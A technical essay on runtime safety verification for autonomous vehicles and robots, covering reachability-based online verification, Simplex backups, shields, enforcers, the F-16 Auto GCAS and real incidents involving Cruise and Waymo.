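Online verification has to check a planned manoeuvre against everything that cars, cyclists and pedestrians might do next, because nobody knows which way they will go. Checking that a route stays a metre away from a liquid on the floor is easy by comparison, because the liquid stays where it is.

Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and his colleagues have worked this method out in most detail for road vehicles. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that with ten other vehicles, five lanes and only 20 possible values for each variable, such as a position or a speed, engineers would have to check about 10⁸² traffic situations beforehand. But a car is in only one situation at any moment, so it has to check only that one.

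The method aims for *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes a collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Althoff and Dolan point out in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* that a car standing in a traffic jam cannot avoid being hit from behind, so no method could guarantee that it will never be in a collision.

### One planning cycle

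The cycle starts with an *intended trajectory*, which specifies where the car will be at each moment. An ordinary planner produces it to give a comfortable ride, on the assumption that other road users will do what is most likely. Any planner can be used, including a neural network, because the later steps don't rely on the planner being right.

The safety software then computes a reachable set for every other road user, which contains all the states they could be in at a given time. From these sets it computes the *occupancy* *O*(*t*), all the ground that any of them could cover at time *t*. The sets would be enormous if a car could do anything, so Pek and colleagues limit them with four assumptions: other vehicles don't exceed a maximum acceleration, don't drive backwards in a lane, stop accelerating at a maximum speed, and change only into lanes that run in the same direction. If a vehicle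 visibly breaks one of these assumptions, the software stops applying it to that vehicle.

The next step is to find out how long the car can follow the intended trajectory before it has to react. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, define two sets for this purpose. The *collision-free set* contains the states *x* in which the car's own outline doesn't overlap the occupancy:

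*F*(*t*) = {*x* : occ(*x*) ∩ *O*(*t*) = ∅}.

A car one metre from a wall and driving towards it at 50 kilometres per hour is still in *F*(*t*), because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. The *invariably safe set* *S*(*t*) therefore contains only the states in *F*(*t*) from which a specific manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, keeps the car in *F*(*t′*) at every later time *t′*. The *time-to-react* is the last moment at which the intended trajectory is still inside *S*(*t*), so an escape is guaranteed to exist until then.

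At that point the software attaches a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency manoeuvre that avoids the whole occupancy and ends in an invariably safe state. It computes a new one for each situation, whereas a backup controller follows a fixed strategy. It first tests whether braking alone is enough, and plans a swerve into the next lane only if it isn't. If the software finds a fail-safe trajectory, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react and the emergency manoeuvre after it. Normally the car doesn't need the emergency manoeuvre, because by then it has verified a new intended trajectory with its own fail-safe trajectory.

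Computing *S*(*t*) exactly would take too long, so Pek and Althoff use a subset of it. This subset contains the states from which the car can stop behind the vehicle in front, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and the states from which the car can swerve past it in time. The occupancies are larger than the true ones. Both approximations make the car more cautious than necessary, so the proof still holds.

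The car itself also strays from its plan because of wind, sensor noise and slippery roads. Althoff and Dolan note that the deviation in an evasive manoeuvre can easily exceed a metre, and a fixed safety margin that wide would keep the car from driving through a narrow gap between parked vehicles. They instead compute a reachable set for the car's own motion, which is narrow when the car drives slowly and wide when it swerves.

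### Why a failed check leaves the car safe

The argument that the car always has a safe plan is a proof by induction. It shows that the car has a safe plan in the first cycle, and that if the car has one in any cycle, it also has one in the next.

The car starts at a standstill in a safe place and sets off only if it can verify its first trajectory. Suppose that in some later cycle it is following a verified trajectory, which ends in a fail-safe emergency manoeuvre. If the next intended trajectory passes the check, the car switches to it. If the check fails, the car keeps to the old trajectory and carries out the emergency manoeuvre at its end, unless a later check succeeds first. That manoeuvre is still valid because the software tested it against every permitted movement of the other road users, including the movements they have made since. The car is safe in both cases and therefore, by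 induction, in every cycle.

The same argument applies when a check takes too long or the computer crashes. Pek and colleagues propose storing the current fail-safe trajectory in a separate memory so that the vehicle's controller can execute it even if the safety software stops working.

The safety proof holds only if other road users make permitted movements. If a car moves outside its predicted set between two planning cycles, the old plan is no longer proven safe, and the new plan fails its check at the same time.

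### Braking behind another car

A single lane is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the self-driving car travels at *v* = 12 metres per second and the car in front at *v*<sub>b</sub> = 10. The self-driving car brakes at *a* = 4 metres per second squared after a reaction time *δ* of 0.3 seconds, and the car in front can brake at up to *a*<sub>b</sub> = 5. Pek and Althoff give the safe distance for a car in front that can brake at least as hard as the one behind:

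*d* = *v*²/2*a* + *vδ* − *v*<sub>b</sub>²/2*a*<sub>b</sub>.

Here *d* = 18 + 3.6 − 10 = 11.6 metres. At any larger gap, the self-driving car can stop in time even if the car in front brakes fully now.

Suppose the gap is 16 metres. The intended trajectory, which assumes that the car in front keeps a steady speed, is to hold 12 metres per second for a while and then change lanes. The gap exceeds the safe distance by 4.4 metres, so the self-driving car could hold its speed for 4.4/12 = 0.37 seconds and still stop in time. Suppose it checks the plan every quarter of a second and approves the plan only if it can safely hold its speed until the next check. The car in front does keep a steady speed, and the gap shrinks by half a metre between checks.

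| Time | Gap | Distance to spare | Can hold speed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16.0 m | 4.4 m | 0.37 s | approved |
| 0.25 s | 15.5 m | 3.9 m | 0.33 s | approved |
| 0.5 s | 15.0 m | 3.4 m | 0.28 s | approved |
| 0.75 s | 14.5 m | 2.9 m | 0.24 s | rejected |

After the rejection, the car falls back on the plan it approved at half a second, which was to hold its speed for at most 0.28 seconds and then brake. If the car in front had braked fully at half a second, its rear bumper would have come to rest 25 metres ahead of where the self-driving car was then. The self-driving car needs 3.4 metres before it gives the command to brake, 3.6 to react and 18 to stop, for a total of 25. It would stop right at the bumper, so a real system adds a margin.

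In fact the car in front is still moving. Once the self-driving car has slowed to 10 metres per second, its safe distance is only 5.5 metres, and a plan to follow at that speed passes the check. The passengers feel half a second of braking.

Swerving would have allowed more time. The car needs about 1.24 seconds, including the reaction time, to move 3.5 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the largest Pek and Althoff allow. It covers 14.8 metres in that time and the braking car in front covers 8.5, so a gap of 6.3 metres is enough if the next lane is free.

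### Trials with a test car

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that picked random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam dummy of a car in its lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 metres per second. After seven seconds, at the time-to-react, the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it steered around a pedestrian who had stepped into the lane. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three cases, and the BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments.

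In these experiments, the car that cut in existed only in the BMW's computer, and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movement. The experiments show that a real car can drive the computed emergency manoeuvres in time, but they show much less about whether real people stay inside their predicted sets.

To find out how often the safety software would interfere in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four afternoon drives in Munich in March 2019, on a 17-kilometre route that took 23 minutes on average. A person drove, and the driver's current steering and pedal input served as the intended trajectory. For safety reasons, the researchers ran the verification on the recordings afterwards. Predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average and planning the fail-safe trajectory took 16.1, which together are well within a control cycle of 100 milliseconds.

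The researchers report the drive with the most interventions, in which 6,056 of 6,157 checks succeeded (98.36 per cent) and 101 failed. They reviewed the failures by hand and judged 47 justified.

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | justified |
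| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | unjustified |
| Solver found no trajectory in a safe situation | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

The missing right-of-way rules caused 61.1 per cent of the unjustified failures. Without these rules, the software had to assume that oncoming cars might turn across the BMW's path even when they had to wait. The solver caused another 25.9 per cent, probably through numerical errors. The remaining 13 per cent came from one vehicle that turned into a car park. The vehicle was no longer on the map, so the software assumed it could drive anywhere.

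Even with a success rate of 98.36 per cent, a check failed about every 14 seconds if this drive lasted the average 23 minutes. But consecutive failures can belong to one incident, as the seven from the car park did, and most failures would go unnoticed. The longest unjustified manoeuvre would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent.

Which failures were justified is also open to dispute. Pek and Althoff count the 18 failures from uncertain sensor data as justified because a verifier has to allow for that uncertainty. A passenger who cares only whether there was any danger might disagree and count 29 of the 101 as justified.

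Because the software never controlled the car, these drives can't be used to measure how many accidents it would prevent. They also don't test the induction, because when the driver came too close to the vehicle in front, the next check started from that position. A car under the software's control would already have begun to brake.

The best-known study of the method, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), tested it on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the researchers built a virtual test environment from data recorded on drives in Munich, and the software looks three to six seconds ahead. The article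 quotes Althoff as saying that the safety module didn't make the car drive any worse. These tests provide better evidence about real traffic patterns than tests with foam dummies, but the vehicle was simulated. The software did not control a real car among ordinary traffic in any of these trials.

### How far "arbitrary" traffic situations extend

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues claim to guarantee legal safety "in arbitrary urban traffic situations". That description is fair for new arrangements of familiar things. If three cars, a cyclist and a van meet at a junction in a way no engineer imagined, the software computes five occupancies and checks the trajectory against all of them. This is a real advance on checking everything at design time, because nobody has to foresee the combination.

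The guarantee holds only under conditions that Althoff and Dolan state. The first is that the sensors detect every relevant road user. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. A child behind a parked van isn't in view, so this software computes no reachable set for the child unless someone extends it to treat hidden areas as possibly occupied.

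The motion bounds also have to be true, and they are hard to choose. In their trials, Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, while the earlier framework used 8. Using 8 in the braking example increases the safe distance from 11.6 to 15.4 metres, and all four checks in the table then fail. The trials also assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, which a jogger exceeds. If the bounds are too narrow, the car approves manoeuvres that it should reject, and the proof does not reveal the error.

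A manoeuvre that has been proved safe can still end in a crash if another driver breaks the law, even though lawful behaviour sounds like the most harmless of the proof's conditions. Suppose the car in front runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead 16 metres ahead of a self-driving car that needs 21.6 metres to stop. Even if the self-driving car reacts at once, it hits the wreck at 6.7 metres per second, or 24 kilometres per hour. Pek and Althoff mention the case of a vehicle ahead crashing into the end of a traffic jam, and reply that the self-driving car would not be accountable. That may well be right in law, but the passengers are still hurt. Whoever decides to deploy such cars therefore needs data on how often other people break the rules, because a proof cannot establish that.

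Dropping an assumption once somebody has broken it helps when there is still time to react. If a car 100 metres away is driving at twice the speed limit, the software raises its bound on that car's speed and recomputes. Dropping the assumption helps much less when a driver swerves across the centre line ten metres ahead, because the accident is already starting when the software can first detect the violation.

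The software still needs a model of whatever is on the road. It can treat a fallen mattress as a stationary obstacle, but it has no basis for predicting the motion of an unknown kind of object that might start to move.

### Sets that grow too fast

Wider bounds on what other road users may do, and fewer assumptions about them, would make the guarantee stronger, but the autonomous car would soon be unable to move. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 metres per second and may brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, up to a limit of 13.9 metres per second. After one second it could be anywhere on a stretch of 4.9 metres. After five seconds the stretch is 58 metres long, and the possible positions of a few such cars block the whole junction.

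The main remedy, already part of the planning cycle, is to verify only the first part of the intended trajectory and a short emergency manoeuvre, so the software never has to predict far ahead. It may be able to verify an overtaking plan step by step even if the plan looks unsafe over its full length, because new measurements rule out most of what other road users could have done.

Some of the excess comes from the calculation itself. A busy junction can have over a hundred pedestrians and cyclists, and the car's computer may not finish a precise prediction for all of them in time. Gruber and Althoff address this in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* with three models of each road user. In the crudest, a vehicle can change its speed and direction instantly but cannot exceed a maximum speed, so its occupancy, the area it could reach, is roughly a disc. The second model limits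 acceleration, and the third assumes that the vehicle follows its lane. Each model's occupancy contains every position the real vehicle could reach, so the overlap of all three does too.

The software starts with the disc. If the car's trajectory doesn't touch it, the software needs no further check for that road user, because a finer model couldn't change the result. If the trajectory does touch the disc, the danger may be real or may come from the crudeness of the model, so the software computes the next occupancy and tests the overlap. It can also reuse the previous cycle's predictions, because an earlier prediction for a given moment includes everything a later prediction for that moment would. If time runs out before the software has proved the trajectory safe, the car executes its fail-safe manoeuvre.

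On a simulated junction with three other vehicles, the method took 12 milliseconds and was 7.9 times as fast as computing all three models every time. On a motorway with two other vehicles, it took 3 milliseconds and was 47.4 times as fast, because the lane-following model was never needed. Both tests looked only 1.7 seconds ahead and involved few vehicles, but the method should matter most in crowded traffic. It also can't make the sets smaller than the most precise models allow.

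To get below that limit, engineers have to assume more about what people do. They can assume that people obey traffic rules. If Pek and Althoff's model had included right of way, the 33 failures in the Munich drive might have disappeared, but the car's safety would then have depended on oncoming drivers giving way. Engineers can also learn the reachable sets from recordings of real traffic, since drivers seldom brake or swerve as hard as their vehicles permit. The guarantee then becomes statistical. Althoff and Dolan allow for bounds that capture, for example, 99.999 per cent of behaviour. If that figure applied to each encounter, a car that met 1,000 others a day would meet one outside its bounds about every 100 days. A fleet of 10,000 such cars would have about 100 of these encounters a day, though most would end harmlessly. Like the thresholds of conformal prediction, learned bounds are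 also reliable only to the extent that the recordings resemble the road the car is on.

### Checking a language model's driving decisions

The method works with any planner, including a language model. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model chooses the manoeuvre, and reachability analysis is used to decide whether the car may carry it out.

A program first describes in words the road, the weather, the car's own speed, and the position and speed of each vehicle nearby. The language model returns a ranked list of actions, each combining a choice of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane (stay, left or right). The program translates each action into a formula of temporal logic. "Decelerate" becomes □(*a* < −0.2), meaning that acceleration stays below −0.2 metres per second squared throughout, and "left lane" becomes ◇□(*in left lane*), meaning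 that the car eventually enters the left lane and remains there. The same formula also includes formal versions of traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance.

The software then computes where the self-driving car could go while obeying the formula and avoiding everyone else. If at any moment the car would have no such place to go, the action cannot be carried out safely, and the software tries the next one on the list. If all of them fail, or the language model doesn't answer in time, the car uses its fail-safe trajectory.

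In one example, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second and its user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane, but the set for that action was empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead left no room. Its second suggestion, keeping speed in the right-hand lane, also failed. The third, slowing down and staying in lane, passed even when the software allowed for everything the other vehicles could do, but failed once the researchers added the traffic rules. One rule requires a safe distance, which the car was going too fast to keep without braking abruptly, and another forbids abrupt braking without a reason. That left only the fail-safe trajectory, which could brake abruptly because the rule counts an emergency manoeuvre as a reason.

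In tests on 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the three suggestions was safe in 99.8 per cent of cases on average. This result is weaker than it appears because the check considered only the recorded movements of the other vehicles, whereas legal safety would require considering all their possible movements. The check also left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded drivers had broken them. The human drivers stayed in their lane in about 98 per cent of the scenes, so most of the decisions were probably easy. There are only twelve possible actions, so a program could check them all without a language model. The language model adds a sensible order of preference, including a response to requests like "drive faster".

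SanDRA uses a simplified model of the car as a point and somewhat overestimates the car's reachable set. Such an overestimate is cautious for other vehicles but optimistic for the car itself, because the set may contain positions that no real steering could reach. An empty set therefore proves that an action is impossible, but a non-empty one doesn't prove that a drivable trajectory exists. A planner still has to find one, and the car needs its fail-safe trajectory in case the planner can't.

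The division of labour is still sound. In SanDRA, the car loses some time on a bad suggestion and moves on to the next, whereas a wrong answer in AESOP, the drone system that consults a language model about alarms, can cancel a justified precaution. Lin and colleagues also tried putting the traffic rules into the language model's instructions, but this made its first suggestions only slightly safer, which is a good reason to enforce such rules in the check.

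### Model checking on a small robot

Reachable sets suit vehicles on roads with lanes and rules. A small robot in a cluttered room has the more basic problem of not getting stuck. If it only turns away from whatever is in front of it, it can end up in a corner, turning left and right for ever, because it considers only one step at a time.

In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) run a model checker on board a robot to plan several steps ahead. When a property fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, which is a path through the model that violates the property. The researchers give the checker the claim that no sequence of moves leads safely past an obstacle, so any counterexample is a sequence that does, and the robot can use it as a plan.

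The model has to be tiny for this to work. The robot's laser scanner measures its surroundings about five times a second. When something blocks the way, the program uses the latest measurements to build a small tree of possible moves, which are driving straight and turning 90 degrees left or right. It first looks for a plan with a single turn and considers plans of three or four steps only if that fails. An earlier system that used a standard model checker, SPIN, took about 3 seconds per plan. The checking took only about 20 milliseconds of that, and compiling the model and passing messages took up the rest. Chandler and colleagues avoid this delay by writing a small checker directly into the robot's own program, which runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In tests with a dead end and a free-standing obstacle, their robot did significantly better than one that planned a single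 step ahead.

The proof covers much less than in the work on cars. The tree contains only the robot's own moves, and the method assumes that nothing else moves, that the scanner's errors stay within a known limit, and that the robot turns roughly as far as commanded. Such a plan would be sound for a delivery robot in a corridor full of parked beds, but it would not account for a nurse walking at 2 metres per second, who covers 40 centimetres between scans.

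## Overriding the system and choosing a fallback

A car that computes a new emergency manoeuvre for every situation needs a fast computer and a detailed model of traffic. Many machines have neither, so engineers build in a backup controller and a way to switch to it, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. The main controller performs well but is unverified, often because it is a neural network. The backup is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe when it takes over in any of a known set of states. A decision module checks each command from the main controller and either passes it on or switches to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

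### When the switch has to act

The backup must take over before the system violates a safety constraint, so the switch needs a counterpart to the invariably safe set used in online verification. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this counterpart the set *R* of recoverable states. If the backup takes over while the system is in *R*, it keeps the system in *R*, and so within the safety constraints, from then on.

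Let *x* be the present state and *u* the command that the main controller proposes. The reachable set Reach(*x*, *u*) contains every state the system could be in at the next control step, allowing for errors in the model. The decision module accepts the command if

Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*,

and otherwise switches to the backup.

Suppose the delivery robot is heading for a closed door that its main controller has misclassified as open. The backup brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs *v*²/2 metres to stop from speed *v*. A state is recoverable if the door is at least that far away. The decision module runs every half second. The main controller continually commands an acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, and the motor may deliver up to 0.2 more or less.

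| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the door now | 2.0 m | 1.4 m |
| Speed now | 1.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Worst-case distance half a second later | 1.38 m | 0.58 m |
| Worst-case speed half a second later | 1.5 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| Distance the backup would then need | 1.13 m | 1.81 m |
| Decision | accept | switch to backup |

At the second step the backup brakes from 1.4 metres per second and stops the robot 0.42 metres short of the door. If the module had tested only for contact, it would have accepted the second command too. That command would have left the robot more than half a metre from the door but moving too fast to stop in time.

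A short formula describes *R* in this example, but engineers often can't find one for complicated machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative in which the module simulates the backup from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated system keeps to the safety constraints and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. This method handles changing surroundings better, but its prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated recovery gets longer.

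The guarantee also depends on the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the backup and the decision module must both run correctly in every control cycle. If a fault in the operating system crashes either one, the guarantee no longer holds.

A module that underestimates the backup takes control too early and reduces the robot's performance unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this loss for a parcel robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. Whether the backup can steer the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divide the bends into ranges and compute the recoverable states for each range at design time. At run time the robot estimates which ranges lie ahead and requires the state to be recoverable in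 all of those, rather than on every possible left or right bend, as a more cautious design would. The robot also has two backups with different settings, and only one of them needs to be able to recover.

On the real robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The module returns control only when the robot is well inside a safe region near the path, because control could otherwise switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step ahead was enough for safety. The real machine doesn't follow those equations exactly, so the team had to use a more realistic simulator to find out how far ahead the module should look. The method can handle a new combination of position, heading and bend, but it has no recoverable set for a bend sharper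 than any the engineers included.

### Correcting single actions with a shield

Simplex disconnects the main controller until the system has recovered, while a shield lets the main controller keep running and removes or replaces only its unsafe actions. Engineers build a shield by modeling the future as a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks the most harmful outcome. An algorithm solves this game at design time.

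Suppose a hospital corridor is divided into numbered squares. Square 0 is a staircase, and square 1 is a ramp where the robot may roll down the stairs whatever it does. The floor is polished, so a robot that drives one square forward may slide one square further. The algorithm first marks square 0 as lost. It then marks every square where every action could lead to a lost square, which adds square 1, and repeats this step until there are no more squares to mark. Squares 2 and 3 stay unmarked because the robot can safely wait there. But the shield blocks driving forward from both, since the robot would reach the ramp from square 2 and might slide onto it from square 3.

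*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a result to hide unsafe actions from a program that learns by trial and error. Engineers can also compute the risk of every action in every state, rather than assume the worst outcome, and hide the actions whose risk is above a chosen limit. In a small simulated world with lava, shielded programs rarely violated the safety rule during training, while an unshielded program learned to score reasonably well but kept violating the rule throughout.

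The robot only has to look up the permitted actions at run time, so most of the computation happens at design time. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) argues that this computation still needs to scale better with the size of the problem, and splits the model into parts that computers can process in parallel. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) limited each computation to 60 seconds and found that two optimised methods were far faster than the basic one. A shield also has to let the system do useful work, which safety alone doesn't measure, because a shield that only allows waiting is perfectly safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore compares shields by the share of actions they allow as well as by safety and speed.

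### Delaying, suppressing and inserting commands

Squares and steps describe a car only crudely, because its speed and distance change continuously between commands. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) write the safety property as a hybrid automaton. This is a state diagram in which each mode, such as "accelerate" or "cruise", has its own equations of motion and a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. A program called an enforcer sits between the controller and the car and uses the equations to predict when a condition will fail.

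In their simulated example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another that travels at a steady 50 kilometres per hour. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, and a faulty controller keeps telling it to accelerate. The automaton allows acceleration only beyond 100 metres. The enforcer changes the commands as follows:

| Time | Distance | Command from the controller | What the enforcer does |
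|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 99 m | accelerate | delays it until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
| 2.0 s and 3.0 s | over 100 m | accelerate | passes it on |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.0 s | 79 m | accelerate | suppresses it |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | none | inserts "decelerate" |

The gap eventually falls below 10 metres without the enforcer, but is still more than 55 metres after 15 seconds with it. The two insertions show the enforcer's advantage over methods that act only when a command arrives, since the controller issues commands once a second and both dangers arose between commands.

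The enforcer is also conservative. Sarwar and colleagues derive its thresholds from a braking formula that would permit about 30 metres per second at a distance of 70 metres, but the enforcer slowed the car when it was doing only 19. They require the enforcer to leave every compliant command alone, but "compliant" means within the thresholds that engineers wrote into the automaton.

An enforcer can exist only if every safe state has an action that leads to another safe state. Engineers have to apply this condition strictly, because the model counts "carry on as before" as an action, even though it doesn't help a car that is about to cross a limit. The equations must also belong to a class for which a computer can solve the prediction problem.

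The three approaches need different things in advance:

| | Engineers must supply | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, in the version by Jäger and colleagues | a verified backup, a model of its motion, recoverable states for every range of conditions | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at worst per decision |
| Shield | a model of the system and its environment, a safety property | mainly at design time; up to 60 s allowed per computation in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* |
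| Enforcer, in the version by Sarwar and colleagues | an automaton with equations, thresholds and a safe action for every state | 4.67 ms on average per command |

The overheads were measured on different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The worst case matters more than the average for a safety function, and only Jäger and colleagues report a worst case.

Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, note that enforcers and shields are fundamentally limited to safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Some enforcers can also ensure that something good eventually happens, but they need partial knowledge of how the system will behave. For example, a delivery robot that stands in the corridor all day satisfies its safety property but delivers nothing. Runtime assurance is the general name for designs that filter an unverified controller.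 *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work in this area for concentrating on collisions and local manoeuvres, and proposes checking whether each high-level command still leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a Simplex-type system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The unverified main controller is the pilot, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control. It returns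 control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

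The hardest design problem was to keep the system from acting when the pilot didn't need it. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. To define interference, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how much time remained at that point before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds, in which an aircraft falling as fast as the student's loses about 1,350 feet. If the system acts with less time than that to spare, it isn't interfering, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

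Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a component it depends on has failed. These exceptions cover the situations where the designers knew that pulling up might be wrong. They could keep the list short because the air above an aircraft is usually empty, the terrain is mapped, and pilots already knew the manoeuvre from training.

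Choosing a fallback is harder when there is more than one danger. An aircraft that climbs to avoid a hill may hit another aircraft or leave the area it is allowed to fly in. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that rejects a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft if the manoeuvre would end in the ground. In a modular design, each danger has its own monitor and recovery, and a switch deals with the most critical danger first, even if that means violating a less critical boundary. The modular parts are easier to verify separately, but the design relies more on the switch.

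ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for this kind of architecture, covers runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft and provides for several recovery functions side by side. Part of the architecture's appeal is economic, because engineers put most of the verification effort into the monitor, the switch and the backup, and don't have to repeat it when they change the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that even with runtime assurance, engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

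### When the fallback doesn't suit the situation

Unlike an aircraft in empty sky, a car has no fallback that is reliably safe. If it stops, it may be on a level crossing, and if it pulls over to the kerb, it may hit a cyclist.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose safety system braked hard when the car strayed from its planned path and came too close to an obstacle. Another component limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. On a sharp turn into traffic, the car couldn't steer quickly enough and drifted towards a concrete barrier, so the safety system slowed it down. The steering limit was stricter at the lower speed, which made the turn even harder. Although each component worked as its designers intended, the braking kept recreating the condition that triggered it,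 and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

A worse failure happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed with the American road safety regulator, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.

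Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane at night is a hazard. Engineers could prove that the manoeuvre reaches the kerb without hitting any road user the sensors track, but the proof would assume that the space under the car is empty. Staying put was a suitable fallback, but the car pulled over because its perception of the crash was wrong. A fallback should work when the normal system has failed, but this car relied on its faulty perception to choose one.

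Engineers can reduce this dependence by asking how bad each fallback would be if the car were wrong about what had happened. Staying put after a scrape blocks a lane for a few minutes, but moving with a person underneath may kill them. Engineers planning for the worst plausible case would therefore keep the car still after any impact until something ruled out a trapped person. The rule needs exceptions, such as a fire or a level crossing, and engineers have to write them in advance, as the designers of Auto GCAS did.

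### When every vehicle asks for help at once

A machine that can't choose a fallback can ask a person. Engineers who plan for this have to decide how many people to employ, and they usually assume when calculating this that requests are independent.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car sends a request for help once every ten hours, and an operator takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 50 minutes of work. Five operators could handle six times as many, so if the requests are independent, a car almost never waits long. Now suppose all 1,000 cars send a request within a few minutes. Answering them takes 500 minutes of work, so with five operators the last car waits about 100 minutes. Such a surge hardly changes the average number of requests per car over a year, so that average can't be used to predict it.

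Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco ran into this problem during a large power cut in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo, the power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. The designers considered each waiting car to be in a safe state, but a street full of waiting cars can hold up an ambulance, and checking a single car will not reveal that danger.

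Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. That addresses power cuts, but a mobile network failure would be harder to handle because it could prompt many cars to ask for help while cutting them off from the people who might answer. The general remedy is to decide what a car does when nobody replies, and to test that behaviour with the whole fleet waiting at once. Operators can also send one answer to every car in the area, such as "the lights are out, treat all junctions as four-way stops", instead of answering each car separately.

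### Design principles for unpredicted events

If designers can't list the situations a machine will face, they can still give it general abilities that are likely to help. Marron and colleagues, who proposed the rule discussed earlier of slowing down when events make no sense, offer a longer list of such abilities. They call an object unexpected if the system has no concept for it, as with the infectious spill, or has the concept but cannot connect it to what is there. The Cruise collision fits the second description, since the software had a concept of pedestrians but didn't apply it to the person under the car.

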